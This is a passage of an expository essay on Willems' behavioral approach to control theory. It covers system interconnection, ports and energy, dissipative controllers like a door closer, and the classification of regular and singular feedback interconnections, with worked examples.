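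The elimination theorem does not cover the tanks, because the square roots make their equations nonlinear, but the elimination can still be done algebraically here. The pair of tanks is now a single part with two terminals and can be used in a larger waterworks.

The modeler did not have to choose an input at any step. In a simpler version of the example, Willems leaves out the pipe and connects the tanks directly. If the pressures at each tank's openings are treated as inputs and the flows as outputs, which is reasonable, the joint equates two inputs, and this is not allowed in a signal-flow diagram. Willems quoted a similar complaint from Karl Åström, a prominent control theorist, who had told a 2006 conference that block diagrams were "unsuitable for serious physical modeling".

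### Ports and the flow of energy

*Bond graphs*, a notation that Henry Paynter developed around 1960, also connect physical parts without assigning directions to signals. They describe each connection by two variables whose product is power, such as voltage and current or velocity and force. Willems thought them much more useful for physical systems than flow diagrams, but he rejected power as the basis for describing connections. Two pins can move at the same velocity while staying a meter apart, so a mechanical joint has to equate positions, and position times force is not power.

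Willems (2010), in *Ports and Terminals*, therefore separated two ideas that bond graphs merge: systems connect through terminals and exchange energy through ports. A *port* of an electrical circuit is a set of terminals whose currents always sum to zero. Only for such a set does it make sense to define the power entering the circuit as

V₁I₁ + V₂I₂ + … + V_pI_p.

The reason is that only differences of potential have physical meaning. Raising every potential by the same amount α has no physical effect, but it changes this expression by α(I₁ + … + I_p), which is zero only if the currents sum to zero. We therefore cannot say how much energy flows along a single wire. When three circuits are wired together, we also generally cannot say how much energy passes from circuit 1 to circuit 2, unless the terminals joining them form a port.

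An ideal transformer shows how the concept of a port is normally used. It has four terminals, with I₁ + I₂ = 0 and I₃ + I₄ = 0, so each pair is a port. Its other laws are V₁ − V₂ = n(V₃ − V₄) and I₃ = −nI₁, where n is the turns ratio. The power entering the first port is n(V₃ − V₄)I₁, and the power entering the second is −n(V₃ − V₄)I₁. These sum to zero, so the energy that enters through one port leaves through the other.

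In mechanics, a port is a set of pins on which the forces sum to zero. A spring qualifies, but a single mass does not, because a force can accelerate it without a counterforce anywhere in the model. For two masses on which the forces do cancel, Willems obtains the kinetic energy

½ · M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂) · (v₁ − v₂)²,

which depends only on their relative velocity. The textbook sum ½M₁v₁² + ½M₂v₂² changes when the observer moves.

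*System Interconnection* (Willems, 2009) lists properties that carry over from parts to any system built from them. If two circuits are *passive*, meaning that the energy anyone can extract from them is limited, their interconnection is also passive. Linearity and time-invariance carry over too.

### Connections without fixed terminals

To describe a system as a graph of parts and terminals, a modeler needs to be able to list each part's terminals before knowing what the part will connect to. Lorch and Tan report three situations in which Willems conceded that this is not possible.

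Gravitation is hard to model by joining systems at terminals. A group of three bodies has three pairwise attractions and a group of two has one, but the combined group of five has ten. The six new attractions are between bodies in different groups, and no terminal of either group accounts for them. Lorch and Tan add that the number of interactions grows faster than n² + m² when groups of n and m bodies combine. Allen Knutson corrected this in a comment on their article, noting that (n + m)² is never more than 2(n² + m²). His correction doesn't resolve the objection, which concerns where the new interactions attach. Another commenter, Steve Huntsman, pointed to the fast multipole method, which reduces the work of computing the attractions among n bodies from order n² to order n. He suggested that such approximations could make a division into parts workable again.

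When bodies collide, roll or slide, connections between them appear and vanish as they move. A behavior can describe this, as in the example of the pendulum next to the cement, but it is harder to represent with a fixed graph. A modeler can place a permanent part between two slightly elastic balls, with a law that makes the force zero whenever there is a gap, but then every pair of balls that might touch needs such a part.

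When heat passes between two bodies along a whole surface, their connection has no finite list of terminals, and the heat flow obeys partial differential equations. Willems wrote that an extension to such "distributed" terminals was "mandatory" for process engineering. This looks more like unfinished work than a flaw in the idea, since the two bodies still share variables, the temperature and heat flow at each point on the surface.

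### Devices with a direction

A more serious difficulty concerns devices that really do work in one direction. An ideal amplifier multiplies a voltage x at its input by a constant K, and its behavior is the set of all pairs with

y = Kx.

Suppose an amplifier with input voltage x and output voltage y is modeled as the set of pairs satisfying y = Kx, with K = 100. A source that holds x at 0.01 volts produces y = 1 volt, as it should. If a source instead holds y at 1 volt, the only pair in the intersection is again x = 0.01 and y = 1. The model therefore predicts that driving the output makes a hundredth of its voltage appear at the input, which doesn't happen in real amplifiers. The set of pairs is the same whichever end is driven, so it cannot represent the fact that driving the input affects the output but not the reverse.

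Lorch and Tan, who raise this case, reply that "ideal amplifier" is not a law of physics, so the procedure requires tearing the device further, down to its transistors, and modeling each one physically. They expect the result to be more realistic but to have at least ten times as many components.

A much smaller refinement already restores the direction. The equation y = Kx leaves out the currents, although every electrical terminal has one. Let i and j be the currents into the input and the output, give the input a resistance of 10,000 ohms and the output a resistance of 10 ohms, and write

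x = 10,000 i, y = 100x + 10 j.

If a 1-volt source is connected to the output and an ordinary resistor of R ohms across the input, the resistor requires x = −Ri. This is compatible with x = 10,000 i only if x and i are both zero, so nothing appears at the input while the source drives j = 0.1 amperes into the output. The false prediction came from omitting half of the terminal variables, not from the definition of interconnection.

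This reply is less convincing for other directed devices. Lorch and Tan report that Willems admitted his approach was not quite adequate for switches and logic devices, equipment that responds to commands, the reactions of humans and animals, and sensors and actuators linked by a controller. An engineer could in principle tear a microprocessor down to its transistors, but none would design a control program that way, and a person's reaction has no known physics to zoom in on.

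Willems specifies direction through the type of a terminal. In his formal account of interconnection, he allows that when terminals process information, joining them may require one to be an input and the other an output. This works, but the direction is then an extra fact attached to the terminal, and the set of trajectories no longer contains everything the modeler needs to know. The exception for information-processing terminals matters because it covers conventional controllers, which turn sensor readings into commands.

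### Interconnection in category theory

Variable sharing appealed to mathematicians who work in *category theory*, the general study of structures and the maps between them. Adam and Dahleh treat a system as a map that places its behavior inside its universum. Interconnecting two systems is then a standard construction called a *pullback*, which consists of all pairs of trajectories, one from each system, that agree on the shared variables. The same construction with the maps reversed, called a *pushout*, glues two surfaces along a common edge. Adam and Dahleh show that variable sharing is gluing of this kind.

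They also separate equations, the *syntax*, from behaviors, the *semantics*. They show that interpreting equations as behaviors respects interconnection, meaning that combining the equations and then finding the behavior gives the same system as finding the behaviors and then combining those. They ultimately aim to study effects that arise only when parts interact, such as cascading failures in infrastructure.

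Others have built diagram languages on the same idea. According to Lorch and Tan, John Baez and Brendan Fong (2015) constructed a "black-boxing" map that sends each circuit of resistors, coils and capacitors to its behavior at the terminals. The map respects composition, so black-boxing two circuits separately and joining the results gives the same behavior as joining the circuits and black-boxing the whole. For linear time-invariant systems in discrete time, Fong, Paolo Rapisarda and Paweł Sobociński (2016) gave a small set of diagram parts and rules. Every such system has a diagram, and two diagrams have the same behavior exactly when the rules turn one into the other. They also characterised Willems' notion of controllability in terms of the diagrams. These results make the framework more exact and easier to compute with, but they do not supply the missing direction of a logic gate.

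### Joining equations and joining trajectories

Whether combined equations match combined behaviors depends on when one eliminates the shared variables. Kirchhoff (2026), in *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical*, shows this for port-Hamiltonian systems, a widely used class of models that describe how power moves between energy stores, resistances and external ports. Engineers usually join such systems by eliminating the port variables at each instant. Every trajectory that comes from joining trajectories of the separate systems satisfies the resulting equations, but the equations can also have solutions that do not arise this way.

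In Kirchhoff's counterexample, a state a and a shared variable y have to satisfy, for one choice of the functions involved,

a⁴y = −a²a′.

At any single instant, some value of y works. If a is not zero, y = −a′/a², and if a is zero, any y works. Eliminating the shared variables instant by instant therefore leaves a unrestricted, so the joined equations allow a = t. But for this trajectory y must equal −1/t², which is infinite at time zero and has an infinite integral over any interval around zero. No continuous or even integrable function y satisfies the equations, so the two original systems, when connected, cannot produce a = t.

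Willems' definition avoids the problem because it requires a whole admissible history of the latent variables, not just a separate value at each instant. Kirchhoff proves that the two ways of joining agree when the structure that routes the power does not vary with the state. He proves the same for the common form of port-Hamiltonian differential equations in which the input does not act directly on the output. For structures that vary with the state, he gives a sufficient condition for agreement, that a certain intersection has the same dimension everywhere, and he knows of no practical example that violates it.

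## A controller as a second set of laws

The two systems in an interconnection have the same role, but in control one is the plant and the other is the controller. Willems used the example of a door-closing mechanism to work out what distinguishes them.

### The door closer

A door closer contains a spring that pulls the door shut and a damper that slows it down. Let θ be the door's opening angle, F_c the force that the closer exerts on the door, and F_e the force from outside, for example from a person pushing. If friction in the hinges is negligible, a door of mass M obeys

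Mθ″ = F_c + F_e.

The closer has a mass M₁ of its own, a damping coefficient D and a spring constant K. It obeys

M₁θ″ + Dθ′ + Kθ = −F_c.

The minus sign is there because the door pushes back on the closer as hard as the closer pushes on the door. Both laws contain the same θ because the two parts move together. Adding them eliminates F_c:

(M + M₁)θ″ + Dθ′ + Kθ = F_e.

Since a door turns, the masses are strictly moments of inertia and the forces are torques. Take M = 9, which suits a 33-kilogram door 90 centimeters wide, with M₁ = 1, K = 40 and D = 36. The combined law is then

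10θ″ + 36θ′ + 40θ = F_e.

The *damping ratio*, D divided by 2√(K(M + M₁)), is 36/40 = 0.9. At a ratio of 1, called critical damping, the damper is just strong enough to keep a door released from rest from swinging past the closed position. If a visitor opens the door to 90 degrees and lets go, it moves as

θ(t) = 90° · e^(−1.8t) (cos 0.87t + 2.06 sin 0.87t),

with t in seconds. It reaches its top speed of 71 degrees per second after half a second. After one second it is 33 degrees open, and after two seconds less than 5. It arrives at the frame after 3.1 seconds, moving at only 0.7 degrees per second. The equation knows nothing of a frame, so in the model the door swings on by about a seventh of a degree before it returns.

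Without the damper, the door would hit the frame after 0.8 seconds at 180 degrees per second. With D = 100, it would still be 27 degrees open after three seconds. The spring involves a compromise too, because a stiffer one makes the door harder to hold open. Holding it at 90 degrees takes a torque of 63 newton-meters, or about 70 newtons at the outer edge, and a spring twice as stiff would double that. Willems recommends a light mechanism, a fairly strong spring and slightly less than critical damping.

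The closer does all this by excluding trajectories. Without a closer, a door can stand half open with nobody touching it, which is the trajectory with θ constant and F_c = F_e = 0. The closer's law excludes this trajectory because it requires F_c = −Kθ whenever the door is at rest.

### Fitting the closer into the usual diagram

In the diagram of intelligent control, F_c would be the control input u and θ the measured output y. The closer's law then reads

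u = −y″ − 36y′ − 40y.

To implement this equation on a microprocessor, an engineer would have to measure the door's angle and differentiate it twice. Differentiation amplifies fast noise, so a sensor error of 0.001 sin(100t) radians would become a spurious torque with an amplitude of 10.6. A steady torque of that size would hold the door 15 degrees open. The real closer doesn't have this problem because it measures nothing. Its y″ term comes from the inertia of metal parts that move with the door.

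The diagram also misplaces cause and effect, as it did with the two welded masses. Both the door and the closer respond to forces by moving, but the diagram requires the closer, as the controller, to take in the angle and put out a force. This makes force a cause in the door and an effect in the closer, although, as Willems points out, the two parts play completely symmetric roles.

The number of state variables also doesn't fit the usual feedback loop. The door has two, its angle and its speed, and so does the closer. In the usual loop these would add up to four, but the door with its closer has only two, so the closer's angle and speed must equal the door's at the moment of attachment. In practice, the installer fits the closer while the door is shut and at rest.

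Counting the closer's mass as part of the plant only partly repairs the diagram. The plant is then 10θ″ = u + F_e and the controller is u = −36θ′ − 40θ, so the plant's two state variables and the controller's none add up to the two of the controlled system. But the controller still differentiates once, so its transfer function is still not proper. The plant also now contains a mass that the designer was free to choose, so it is no longer the door that the designer started with.

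Willems thought the example was ordinary and listed car suspensions, operational amplifiers, and many temperature and pressure regulators as similar cases. He even doubted that the feedback amplifier, a founding example of the field, fits the usual idea of feedback, because its active device is in the forward path, not the feedback path.

### The control problem

If control does not require sensors, actuators and signals, its problem needs a statement that mentions none of them. Willems starts from a plant with behavior P and a family 𝒞 of *admissible controllers*, which are systems with the same time set and signal space as the plant. Choosing a controller C from the family produces the controlled behavior

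P ∩ C.

Control theory then has three tasks: describing the admissible controllers, describing the properties the controlled behavior should have, and finding an admissible controller that gives it those properties.

For the door, P is the set of all histories (θ, F_c, F_e) with 9θ″ = F_c + F_e. The family 𝒞 contains one closer for each choice of positive M₁, D and K. The desired properties are that the door closes quickly without banging and that people can open it easily. One way to search 𝒞 is to choose K according to the effort visitors will accept, make M₁ as small as the hardware allows, and then calculate D from the damping ratio. With K = 40 and M₁ = 1, a damping ratio of 0.9 gives D = 36.

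The first two tasks are needed because some sets of laws solve the problem in unwanted ways. The law F_e = 0 would keep visitors from disturbing the door, but no device attached to the door can impose it. In his 1998 lecture, Willems excluded such controllers by requiring that outside disturbances stay free after the interconnection. The law θ = 0, which describes a door nailed shut, meets that requirement because people can still push as hard as they like, so it is ruled out only by the demand that they be able to open the door.

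The lecture also covers the usual case, in which the plant has to-be-controlled variables w and control variables c, and the controller's laws apply only to c. Eliminating c as a latent variable gives the controlled behavior of w. In the door example, the closer restricts θ and F_c, which, combined with the door's law, restricts how the door responds to F_e.

Intelligent control also fits this statement, with 𝒞 as the set of algorithms that turn sensor readings into commands. *Interconnected Systems* (Willems, 2008) calls it an "important special case". In the 1997 paper, Willems noted that an engineer can implement the same stabilizing law with springs or with sensors and actuators. For example, either a spring and damper or a motor running a program could implement the law u = −36θ′ − 40θ.

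### What makes one part the controller

The combined law of the door and its closer does not show which part is the controller. Its coefficient of 10 does not show that 9 came from the door and 1 from the mechanism. Even the separate laws do not identify the controller. Suppose an engineer starts with the spring-and-damper mechanism alone, which obeys θ″ + 36θ′ + 40θ = 0. Released at 90 degrees, it is still 3 degrees from its rest position after three seconds. The engineer then adds a mass of 9, and the mechanism comes within a tenth of a degree in the same time. The equations are the same as those of the door and its closer, but here the mass is the controller.

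Willems therefore kept the distinction between plant and controller but said it was justified only from an "evolutionary" point of view. He meant that we can tell the two apart only after we understand "the genesis of the controlled system" and the purpose behind it. The door was there first, and somebody added the closer so that it would close by itself.

Willems keeps more of the usual picture of control than the symmetric formula P ∩ C suggests. He no longer requires control inputs or measured outputs, but he still starts from two separate parts, a fixed plant and an unknown controller. He also keeps a designer who stands outside both and chooses the controller. The family 𝒞 represents what the designer can do, and the desired properties represent what the designer wants. Neither is a variable of the plant or the controller, so no trajectory in P ∩ C contains the designer's choice.

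The choice also comes at a different time than in the usual picture, in which, as Willems put it, control becomes "decision making on the basis of observations". For the door, no decisions remain once somebody has picked the closer. The same is true of a thermostat's program if we treat its responses to all possible readings as one law, which an engineer selects before switching it on. The resulting behavior describes what can happen with the chosen controller. To say what would have happened with D = 100, we have to return to the family 𝒞 and intersect the plant's behavior with that of another controller.

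For a door and its closer, history is a plausible way to decide which is the controller. But a system's behavior doesn't determine its history, since two systems with the same trajectories can have different histories, as with the added mass. On Willems' account, then, whether something is a controller depends on what someone set out to do, and is not a property of a dynamical system as linearity is.

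### Controllers without an energy source

The door closer has no energy source, and Willems asked which systems a controller like it can stabilize. He considered calling intelligent control "active" and his own view of control "passive", but decided to reserve "passive" for devices that absorb energy.

The concepts needed to study the question come from his own work of the 1970s. A *supply rate* s is a function of a system's variables, possibly including their derivatives, that gives the rate at which energy flows into the system. A *storage function* V gives the amount that the system holds. The system is *dissipative* with respect to s if, on every trajectory and for any two times t₀ ≤ t₁,

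V(t₁) − V(t₀) ≤ ∫ s dt,

where the integral runs from t₀ to t₁. The stored amount can rise by no more than what came in, and the difference is lost, for example as heat. Polushin (2026), in *Interconnections of Dissipative Networks Through a Dynamic Scattering Controller*, puts this definition in behavioral terms by treating the storage as a latent variable. A passive system is the special case in which s is the power supplied and V is never negative. The definition also allows supply rates that are not physical power.

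For the door, the power supplied is (F_c + F_e)θ′ and the storage is the kinetic energy, 4.5θ′². For the closer, the power supplied is −F_cθ′ and the storage is 0.5θ′² + 20θ², which includes the energy of the spring. Differentiating each storage and using the laws of motion gives

(4.5θ′²)′ = F_cθ′ + F_eθ′,
(0.5θ′² + 20θ²)′ = −F_cθ′ − 36θ′².

The energy that leaves one part through F_c enters the other, so these terms cancel in the sum:

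(5θ′² + 20θ²)′ = F_eθ′ − 36θ′².

The visitor supplies the energy that closes the door. Opening it to 90 degrees stores about 49 joules in the spring, and the damper turns that energy into heat as the door swings back. When the door is shut and at rest, the total stored energy is zero and cannot rise unless somebody pushes, so this closer can never open the door by itself. A device that opens the door needs a supply of energy, or at least a spring that somebody has already wound.

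A controller without an energy source can stabilize an unstable plant. In suitable units, a stick standing upright obeys θ″ = θ + F for small angles θ from the vertical, and it falls over if F = 0. A spring and damper with F = −2θ′ − 2θ change the law to θ″ + 2θ′ + θ = 0, so the stick returns to the vertical.

Repášová and van Waarde (2026), in *A Generalized Stability Theorem for Interconnections of Dissipative Behaviors*, prove general conditions under which two dissipative systems are stable once joined. They consider linear time-invariant systems that share all their variables, with supply rates and storage functions that are quadratic in the variables and their derivatives. Suppose the systems satisfy V₁′ ≤ s₁ and V₂′ ≤ s₂, with neither storage ever negative. Their first theorem requires constants α₁ > 0 and α₂ ≥ 0 such that

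α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ ≤ 0

on every trajectory of the interconnection. The weighted total α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ then cannot grow. If V₁ also vanishes only on the zero trajectory, the interconnection is stable, in the sense that every trajectory stays bounded from time zero on. The theorem covers the classical result that two passive systems in a feedback loop are stable together. It also covers the *small gain theorem*, which guarantees stability if the product of the two systems' amplification factors is less than one.

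The door closer meets these conditions when nobody pushes. Let the closer be system 1 and the door system 2, with α₁ = α₂ = 1. The supply rates −F_cθ′ and F_cθ′ add up to zero, and the closer's storage vanishes only if θ is always zero. This shows that trajectories stay bounded, but a door closer should also shut the door. To guarantee that trajectories die out, the theorem requires V₁′ < s₁ on every trajectory of system 1 except the zero trajectory. The closer doesn't satisfy this requirement, because it dissipates no energy when held open at a constant angle. Repášová and van Waarde solve the same problem in one of their examples by looking at the constant trajectories of the interconnection, which also works here. If the door and closer together lost no energy at any time, θ would be constant, and with nobody pushing, the combined law would give 40θ = 0. So every trajectory except the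 zero trajectory loses energy, and the door closes.

Their main theorem adds a term that depends on both systems. It requires a quadratic function Γ with

Γ′ ≥ α₁s₁ + α₂s₂

on the interconnection, and it concludes stability if α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ − Γ is positive on every trajectory but zero. V₁ and V₂ may now take negative values. The upright stick needs this freedom, since its own storage, ½θ′² − ½θ², is negative whenever the stick is tilted and momentarily at rest. Adding the spring's θ² gives ½θ′² + ½θ², which is positive, so the theorem applies with Γ = 0.

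The term Γ is needed when part of the energy belongs to the link between the systems. Consider two oscillators with positions y₁ and y₂, each of which pushes on the other with a force equal to its own position:

y₁″ + y₁′ + ay₁ = y₂, y₂″ + y₂′ + ay₂ = y₁.

The supply rates are y₁′y₂ and y₂′y₁. Each can be positive or negative, and so can every weighted sum of the two, so the first theorem does not apply. But their plain sum is the derivative of y₁y₂, so Γ = y₁y₂ works. The function to check is

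½(y₁′² + y₂′²) + ½a(y₁² + y₂²) − y₁y₂,

which is positive whenever a > 1. The condition is sharp here: if a < 1 and both oscillators start at the same position, they run away together. Repášová and van Waarde use the same Γ for *negative imaginary* systems, a class whose supply rate is the input times the derivative of the output. In general, a computer can search for α₁, α₂ and Γ by solving matrix inequalities. The theorem is so far limited to two linear systems that share all their variables, and Repášová and van Waarde name larger networks, partial interconnections and nonlinear systems as future work.

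The theorem determines whether a given controller works, whereas Willems had asked what such controllers can achieve. In *Stabilization with J-Dissipative Controllers*, Kaneko and Rapisarda (2005) answered part of his question for plants with two variables, using the supply rate w₁² − w₂². With w₁ = (V + I)/2 and w₂ = (V − I)/2, this rate equals the electrical power VI. They compute a matrix from the plant and the exact controlled behavior that the designer wants. If a dissipative controller achieves that behavior, it has as many unstable poles as the matrix has negative eigenvalues. This number matters because their definition of dissipativity allows negative storage, so a controller with unstable poles can qualify even though its stored energy has no lower limit.

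In their example, the plant is w₁ = (2/3)w₂ + (1/6)w₂′, and the target contains only combinations of e^(−t) and e^(−2t). The matrix has rows (3/8, 5/18) and (5/18, 2/9) and no negative eigenvalues. The controller they find,

w₂″ + (15/4)w₂′ + (17/4)w₂ = (3/4)w₁′ + (15/4)w₁,

is stable. Substituting the plant's law leaves w₂″ + 3w₂′ + 2w₂ = 0, which is exactly the target. Kaneko and Rapisarda left open the case closest to Willems' question, where the designer asks only for stability and does not specify the controlled behavior.

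## How far controller and plant can be separated

A thermostat can take over a house at any temperature, but an installer fits a door closer while the door is shut and at rest. Willems turned this difference into a classification of interconnections. It uses two numbers that every linear time-invariant differential system has: p, the number of its independent laws, and n, its state dimension. The interconnection of a plant P and a controller C is *regular* if the numbers of independent laws add up:

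p(P ∩ C) = p(P) + p(C).

It is a *regular feedback* interconnection if the state dimensions also add up:

n(P ∩ C) = n(P) + n(C).

In a regular interconnection, no law of the controller repeats or contradicts a law of the plant. In a regular feedback interconnection, each part also keeps its own memory. Both conditions treat plant and controller alike, so they measure how independent the two are but cannot show which one is the controller.

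### A resistor, a wire and a nullator

The plant w′ = u is enough to show the differences. It has one law and one state variable, w. It can describe a one-farad capacitor with voltage w and current u flowing into it.

A one-ohm resistor across the capacitor imposes u = −w. The joined system satisfies w′ = −w, so the voltage decays as e^(−t), and its initial value determines the whole trajectory. The resistor has no memory, so the state dimensions add to 1 + 0 = 1.

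A wire across the capacitor imposes w = 0. This law is independent of the capacitor's, so the interconnection is regular. But the only remaining trajectory is w = u = 0, so the state dimension drops from 1 to 0. The wire's law can take effect only if w is already zero, because a charged capacitor would need an infinite current to lose its voltage instantly.

A *nullator* is a circuit whose port allows neither voltage nor current, so it imposes two laws, w = 0 and u = 0. The capacitor adds a third, w′ = u. Since w = 0 and w′ = u already imply u = 0, only two of the three laws are independent, so the interconnection is not regular.

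| | Resistor | Wire | Nullator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's laws | u = −w | w = 0 | w = 0, u = 0 |
| Independent laws, separately and joined | 1 + 1, joined 2 | 1 + 1, joined 2 | 1 + 2, joined 2 |
| State dimensions, separately and joined | 1 + 0, joined 1 | 1 + 0, joined 0 | 1 + 0, joined 0 |
| Can start | at any voltage | only at w = 0 | only at w = 0 |
| Kind of interconnection | regular feedback | regular | not regular |

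### Connecting systems that already have a past

P ∩ C contains the trajectories that obey the laws of both plant and controller for all time, as if the two had always been connected. In practice, the controller is usually connected later. Willems therefore gave a second condition for regular feedback, which he described as equivalent to the first. It requires that for any plant trajectory, any controller trajectory and any moment, some trajectory in P ∩ C can continue both pasts from that moment on without violating the laws of either system.

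Suppose the capacitor holds 5 volts with no current flowing, while the resistor has been in another circuit with w = 2 and u = −2. Once they are connected, both can follow w = 5e^(−t) and u = −5e^(−t). The capacitor's voltage does not jump, and the resistor's can jump from 2 to 5 because the resistor has no memory. A capacitor at 5 volts and a wire cannot follow a common trajectory after connection, because the capacitor's voltage would have to jump to 0.

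The problem with the wire is an *impulse*, an infinitely high and infinitely short spike in one of the variables. In *Impulse free interconnection of dynamical systems*, Vinjamoor and Belur (2010) give sparks in electrical switching and jerks in mechanical couplings as everyday examples. Sometimes waiting for a suitable moment to connect the systems is enough to avoid an impulse. They mention the lamps that engineers use to judge when they can connect two electric generators.

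In *Compatibility of Behavior Interconnections*, Julius and van der Schaft based their version of the condition on the causal principle that connecting two systems should affect only their future. Their definition also covers nonlinear and discrete-event systems. They call an interconnection *uniformly compatible* if it can start at any moment without preparation, and *weakly compatible* if auxiliary systems, called directors, can first steer each part onto a common trajectory. For the capacitor and the wire, the director could be a current source that draws 5 amperes for one second, removing the 5 volts.

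For linear systems, Julius and van der Schaft proved that every regular interconnection is weakly compatible, but some weakly compatible interconnections are not regular. For example, the nullator is a redundant controller, but it can take over a drained capacitor just as the wire can. Other non-regular interconnections cannot start even with preparation. If the plant is w′ = −w and the controller imposes w = 0, the plant has no free variable that could be used to bring w to zero in a finite time, so the controller cannot be connected once the plant is moving.

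The equivalence that Willems stated has a small exception. If two systems both have w = 0 as their only law, they can be joined at any moment, but the interconnection is not regular because both impose the same law. Vinjamoor and Belur regard such cases, in which the shared laws contain no derivatives, as pathological, and they make regularity an explicit requirement for regular feedback.

### Drawing the interconnection as a loop

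Willems' definitions do not mention inputs or outputs, but his Theorem 8 brings back the feedback loop. It states that for every regular interconnection, the variables can be divided into three groups, u, y₁ and y₂, so that

- the plant has inputs u and y₂ and output y₁,
- the controller has inputs u and y₁ and output y₂,
- the joined system has input u and outputs y₁ and y₂.

Belur (2003) notes in *Control in a behavioral context* that, conversely, every feedback loop is a regular interconnection. The loop has as many outputs as its two parts have in total, and any system has as many outputs as independent laws. An interconnection is therefore regular exactly when it can be drawn as a feedback loop.

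The proof uses a determinant. For the capacitor and the wire, the columns for w and u give the matrix

ξ  −1
1  0

with determinant ξ·0 − (−1)·1 = 1. Each product takes one column from the plant's law and the other from the controller's, and so corresponds to one way of assigning the outputs. The product ξ·0 would make w the capacitor's output and u the wire's output, but it is zero because the wire's law does not contain u. The other product is not zero, so the wire's output is the voltage w = 0 and the capacitor's output is the current u = w′. If the laws are independent, the determinant formed from the output columns is not zero, so at least one product must survive.

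In this loop the capacitor acts as a differentiator, whose transfer function is improper. Willems calls a feedback interconnection with an improper transfer function *singular*.

An engineer with a voltage sensor and a controllable current source cannot reassign the outputs like this. Belur and Trentelman (2002), in *Stabilization, Pole Placement, and Regular Implementability*, showed that a suitable controller still exists. If some regular controller leaves the to-be-controlled variables without any freedom, then another controller achieves the same result by taking the sensor readings as inputs and driving some or all of the actuators. To find it, one adds multiples of the plant's laws to the controller's. For the wire, adding w′ − u = 0 to w = 0 gives

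u = w′ + w.

Substituting this into w′ = u gives w = 0, as required. But this controller has to differentiate the measured voltage, and controllers found this way are generally not proper.

Willems proves in Theorem 12 that a regular feedback interconnection can be written as a classical feedback loop, with the variables grouped so that the transfer functions of the plant, the controller and the joined system are all proper. For the capacitor and the resistor, the loop consists of an integrator, 1/s, and a gain of −1. According to Vinjamoor and Belur, earlier work by M. Kuijper showed that regular feedback is equivalent to *well-posedness*, the textbook requirement that outside signals added at the two junctions of a loop produce responses with proper transfer functions.

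Different kinds of interconnection can produce the same controlled behavior. The resistor produces w′ = −w, but so do u = −2w − w′, which differentiates w, and infinitely many other regular controllers. A uniqueness result by Vinjamoor and Belur implies that only u = −w achieves this behavior by regular feedback.

### Three ways to hold a stick upright

Willems illustrated the classification with a rod that has a mass at its upper end and a movable base, like a stick balanced on a hand. Near the upright position, one horizontal direction is enough to show the idea. Let q be the position of the mass and r the position of the base. If the unit of time is the square root of the rod's length divided by the acceleration of gravity, about a third of a second for a one-meter rod, then

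q″ = q − r.

The plant has one law and two state variables, q and q′. If the base stays at r = 0, any small displacement of the mass grows.

One solution, which Willems called "a harsh measure", is to fix both ends in place, so that q = 0 and r = 0. This gives three laws for two variables, so the interconnection is not regular.

Another is to move the base according to the position and speed of the mass, for example

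r = 2q + 2q′.

The base then moves further out than the mass, which tips the stick back. Substitution gives q″ + 2q′ + q = 0, so the stick returns to the vertical. The interconnection is regular, but the plant has state dimension 2, the controller 1 and the joined system only 2. The feedback is singular because the controller differentiates q. Willems pointed out that it is also memoryless feedback of the plant's state, a standard textbook design. An engineer who can measure the speed directly does not have to differentiate q.

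A controller with memory can avoid differentiation even if it measures only q. For example, take

r′ + 3r = 4q′ + 4q.

Its transfer function from q to r is 4(s + 1)/(s + 3), which is proper. Eliminating r gives

q‴ + 3q″ + 3q′ + q = 0,

and every solution dies out. The state dimensions add up as 2 + 1 = 3, so this is regular feedback, and the controller can take over at any moment while the stick is still close to upright.

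The door closer's law is like the second of these laws. It is independent of the door's law, so the interconnection is regular, but the door and the closer have two state variables each, and the joined system has only two in total. Suppose someone latches a resting closer onto a door that is turning at 70 degrees per second. If the door's moment of inertia is nine times the closer's, the door's speed drops at once to 63 degrees per second, which takes an impulsive force. After that, the pair moves smoothly. Vinjamoor and Belur showed that no starting values of the joined system produce an impulse, so the impulse occurs only at the moment of attachment.

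They also proved that no other controller can make the door move in the same way by regular feedback. When nobody pushes the door, it has two state variables and so does the target, which leaves none for the controller. Without state variables, the controller has no memory and can only hold the angle at zero or make the force proportional to it, like a spring. A spring alone leaves the door swinging forever, because damping depends on the speed.

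### Whether these are real controllers

A control engineer could object that only regular feedback should count as control. The case against differentiation is strong when the controller works from measurements. Suppose the engineer implements u = w′ + w electronically to hold the capacitor at zero, and the sensor has an error of 0.01 sin(100t) volts. The capacitor voltage then oscillates with an amplitude of about 1 volt. With the same sensor, the law u = −w keeps the error to about 0.0001 volts.

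The differentiating controller is also fragile because it relies on its w′ term exactly cancelling the capacitor's. If its differentiator is 1% too weak, the interconnected system obeys 0.01w′ = w, and any voltage on the capacitor grows as e^(100t).

A wire has neither problem, because it measures nothing. The same is true of a car's damper, which exerts a force F = −Dq′ on a car body at height q without a sensor to measure q. Willems concluded that singular feedback is useful in practice and need not amplify noise. His examples support this for physical attachments, but they don't show that the same equation works when a processor has to compute it from noisy readings.

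Whether a device is singular also depends on how detailed the model is. A real wire has some resistance. If the resistance is 0.01 ohms, the wire's law is u = −100w, which gives regular feedback. Connecting this wire to a capacitor at 5 volts produces a current that starts at 500 amperes and dies away within a few hundredths of a second. Similarly, if the arm between the door and the closer can bend slightly, the closer can have its own angle, and all four state variables remain. A defender of the usual picture can therefore treat singular feedback as the limit of ordinary feedback with very stiff connections. The simpler model is still useful because its restriction on when the parts can be joined shows where large currents or forces would occur.

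Non-regular controllers are harder to defend. In 1997, Willems left open whether to allow them. He did not think it obviously unreasonable to fix a mass in place or to connect a nullator to a circuit, and he noted that engineers can build nullators as active circuits.

The main argument against interconnections that are not regular came from Belur and Trentelman, who considered disturbances that the plant's model leaves out. They proved that an interconnection is regular exactly when every disturbance that was free in the plant stays free after the controller is connected, however the disturbance enters the plant. If a stray current d also flows into the capacitor, the capacitor's law becomes w′ = u + d. The wire can hold w = 0 for any d by carrying the current u = −d, but the nullator also requires u = 0, which is possible only if d = 0. A device at the port cannot stop a stray current that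 arises elsewhere in the circuit, so in practice one of the nullator's two laws must fail.

The pinned mass is a weaker example than it appears. A real pin fixes the position of the mass, but it pushes back when something pushes the mass, so its force is not always zero. Described this way, the pin is a regular controller. The nailed stick also becomes regular once the model includes the force that the nail exerts on the mass. The first interconnection seemed non-regular because the description gave the controller an extra law, and the second because the description of the plant left out a variable.

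Excluding non-regular controllers is also a minor restriction. Julius and van der Schaft proved that, for linear systems that share all their variables, a regular controller can achieve any controlled behavior that a weakly compatible controller achieves. In the capacitor example, the wire can replace the nullator.

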